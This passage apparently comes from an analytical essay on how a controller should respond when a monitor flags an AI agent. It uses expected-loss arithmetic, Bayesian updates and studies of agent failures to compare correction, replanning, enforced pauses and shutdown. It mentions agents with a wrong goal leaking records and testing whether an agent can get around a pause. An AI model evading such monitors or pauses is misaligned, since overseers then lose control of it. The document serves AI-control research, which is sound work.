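A ladder can do better than any single response if failures show up quickly. Suppose the controller tries correction first and, if the plan is broken, loses five minutes before replanning. The loss from a broken plan is then 13 instead of 30, and the expected loss after a bare flag falls from 6.2 to 4.5. But if the database is rejecting records, starting with correction has an expected loss of 11.5, compared with 9.1 for replanning at once. The controller can therefore use expected loss to decide where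 on the ladder to start.

### Which numbers matter most

The numbers for a wrong goal are the least certain. After a bare flag, a wrong goal has a probability of only 0.5% but accounts for about a third of the expected loss from correction. The pause would be better if that probability were above 1.6%, with the other probabilities reduced in proportion, or if a wrong goal did about three times as much harm as assumed under every response that leaves the agent active.

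The best response also depends on the ordinary losses. If correcting a local mistake took seven minutes instead of two, replanning would be slightly better than correction after a bare flag. After the suspicious note, the pause is the best choice unless the investigation is delayed by more than nine extra minutes, in which case locking the databases would be better.

### How false alarms change the choice

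The probability that a flag is right depends on how often the agent diverges as well as on the quality of the monitor. Let b be the share of runs in which the agent diverges, s the share of those runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of healthy runs that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flag is right is:

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Nanda and colleagues' classifiers found misbehaviour in 29.2% of about 43,000 runs of Meta's coding agent, which gives an empirical starting point for b. They required at least 80% of each classifier's flags to be right. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of diverged runs and wrongly flags 8% of healthy ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 runs.

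| Runs that diverge | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 232 | 57 | 80% |
| 7.7% | 62 | 74 | 46% |
| 2% | 16 | 78 | 17% |

The middle row roughly matches the 54.5% chance of a false alarm in the database example. As an agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of the flags it triggers are false alarms, so milder responses become more attractive unless the possible harm is severe.

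A new model can change these rates. In Meta's data, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 reduced instruction-following failures from 18.7% to 13.2% of runs, but increased endless loops from 2.2% to 3.6%. A company should therefore re-estimate its probabilities after each model change.

The same method can update the probabilities of all four causes when new evidence arrives. The controller multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if that cause is the true one, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The next table shows this calculation for a database log that shows rejected records.

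| Cause | Probability before | Chance of seeing rejections | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 54.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Local mistake | 35% | 8% | 2.8% | 20% |
| Broken plan | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 69% |
| Wrong goal | 0.5% | 14% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

The evidence should come from a source the agent can't alter. The controller should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two monitors run on the same model and read the same record, the second flag adds little because both may have made the same mistake.

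Demanding more certainty before intervening reduces false alarms, but it can't fix a response that does more harm than good. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for undoing an agent's last action, from a 40% to a 90% predicted chance of failure. The agent did worse at every threshold than it did without intervention.

### When to diagnose first

Finding out more before choosing a response is worth:

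lowest expected loss without the diagnosis − expected loss when the controller can respond to the result

After a flag with no diagnosis, the lowest expected loss is 6.2 minutes. A perfect diagnosis would let the controller continue after a false alarm, correct a local mistake, replan when the plan is broken and pause an agent with a wrong goal. The expected loss would fall to 1.7 minutes, so a diagnosis can reduce it by up to 4.6 minutes (calculated from unrounded figures).

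A less informative check can also be worthwhile. If a second count of the records shows only whether the alarm is false, it reduces the expected loss to 4.7, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 1.6 minutes.

Proposition 5 in Tewari's model applies this reasoning to damaged plans. With the baseline numbers and no penalty for changing the plan, the threshold for replanning is an effective depth of 0.32. Suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.52. Replanning without measuring is worth 37.0. An agent that measures first can repair the shallow damage, worth 39.2, and replan after the deep damage, worth 37.0. The average is 38.1, so the measurement is worth 1.1.

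If the two possible depths were 0.4 and 0.8, measuring would have no value because the agent should replan either way. "Always replan" is then the best rule, if replanning is better than giving up. Tewari also shows that greater uncertainty doesn't always make diagnosis more valuable, because the extra possibilities may all lie on the side of the threshold where the agent would already have made the right choice.

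The controller has to subtract any harm the agent does during the diagnosis from the benefit of diagnosing the problem, and it must finish the diagnosis before the deadline for switching to the fallback. If it can block the agent's risky actions in the meantime, it has more time to find out what went wrong.

### A margin against flipping between responses

As evidence arrives, the best choice can alternate between two responses. Each switch takes time, so the controller should switch only if the new response is better than the current one by more than a set margin.

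Suppose new evidence in the bare-flag case moves probability between a local mistake and a broken plan. Without a margin, the controller switches between correction and replanning whenever the chance of a broken plan crosses 16%. With a two-minute margin, it switches to replanning when that chance rises above 24% and returns to correction only when it falls below 9%.

The margin should roughly match the penalty for switching. Tewari's results for repeated disruptions support this. In all 25 random cases tested, raising the penalty for revising a plan widened the range of problems an agent should tolerate or left it unchanged.

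A margin is less suitable for deciding when to pause the agent, since waiting for clearer evidence could let an agent with a wrong goal do serious damage. The controller can pause the agent as soon as pausing has the lowest expected loss, and apply the margin when deciding whether to let it resume.

### The case for stopping first

A supporter of stopping first can accept the expected-loss method and still object that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to use it. In the example, the choice between correction and a pause depends on whether the chance of a wrong goal is 0.5% or 2%. Vasudev and colleagues' critic was good at ranking runs by risk, but its probability estimates were off by an average of 13 to 36 percentage points, depending on the agent. After adjustment, the average error was still 13 to 15 points. A critic with 23 times as many parameters ranked runs no better.

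Those errors concern ordinary failures, which are common enough to measure. Wrong goals are rarer. If a company investigated 100 flags and found no wrong goals, the true rate could still be about 3%. It would need to investigate about 190 flags and find no wrong goals to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1.6%. Even then, past flags are a poor guide to what attackers will do, because they can change their methods.

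Wrongly choosing correction is also far more serious than wrongly choosing an enforced pause, because correction can lose anywhere from 1 to 400 minutes, while a pause loses only 10 to 30. If the probabilities are unknown and the aim is to limit the worst possible loss, the pause is the better choice. In real cases, a wrong goal can do much more harm than the loss of 400 minutes of work, and a leak of customer records is permanent.

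By this argument, an enforced pause is better than an immediate shutdown because it preserves the agent's work and lets a person choose the next response. Qin and colleagues apply the same caution to their own layer, so if it crashes, the robot halts instead of continuing without supervision.

### The case for responding by degrees

One argument for a graded response is that most flags are not emergencies. Pausing after a bare flag uses about four more minutes of staff time on average than correcting the agent, or about 68 hours a month for a company with 1,000 such flags. The total would be higher if many agents paused at once and had to queue for help. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that halting by default can also cause failures when a task can't wait.

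Needless stops may also lead a company's employees to disable the monitor, much as pilots learned to ignore ground-collision warnings that came too often.

Stopping first can lose its benefit if employees disable the controller. After the suspicious note, pausing has an expected loss of 11.2, replanning 23.4 and continuing 36.0. Suppose employees tolerate a controller that replans but sometimes disable one that pauses, which leaves the agent to continue. If they disable it more than 49% of the time, always pausing has a higher expected loss than replanning.

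A graded approach has to include leaving the agent alone, because even mild responses can do harm. On one set of questions, Vasudev and colleagues' agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions. Undoing its actions at random on about 20% of steps reduced this to 48%. Nearly all the harm from the critic's interventions came in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded, so the researchers suggest not intervening that early. Waiting is sensible for corrections, but it would be dangerous with an agent that can delete a database in its first step.

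If corrections cause more runs to fail than they save, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the task twice and keeping the better result. Always picking the better result would have raised success by 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with 4 to 8 for correcting exactly the runs that were going to fail. Running the task twice works for research questions but not for payments.

### What would decide between them

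The choice of response depends most on how much harm the agent could still do. The table shows how this changes whether to correct or pause the agent after a flag, keeping the other losses the same as before.

| What an agent with a wrong goal could still do | Loss if the controller corrects it (minutes) | A pause is better if the chance of a wrong goal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Damage a test copy | 60 | 17% |
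| Damage some live records | 400 | 1.6% |
| Delete the only copy of the database | 10,000 | 0.06% |

Companies can't reliably estimate a probability as low as 0.06%, so they should stop an agent first whenever it could delete the only copy of the data. If the agent works on a test copy, they can safely use a graded response even when their estimates are poor. Limiting an agent's access therefore also makes it easier to choose a response.

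A company can also investigate a random sample of flags, including those that a correction seemed to resolve, to find out how many involved a wrong goal. Unannounced tests would show how quickly someone responds to a pause and whether the agent can get around it. Records of how often employees disable the monitor would show whether they accept the interruptions. There is a stronger case for stopping the agent first if people respond quickly and rarely disable the monitor. If pauses sit in long queues and employees often work around the monitor, there is a stronger case for a graded approach or a safe fallback.

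The best rule can differ from step to step, so a controller can combine several. Fixed rules can block irreversible actions and cut off the agent's access when there is strong evidence that it has a wrong goal. For other flags, the controller can choose the first response by expected loss and then escalate through a set order of responses, with a limit on the number of attempts. Once the company has enough paired runs, a trained selector can improve the loss estimates for correction and replanning. The shutdown decision should stay with the fixed rules, because a selector will have few examples to learn it from.
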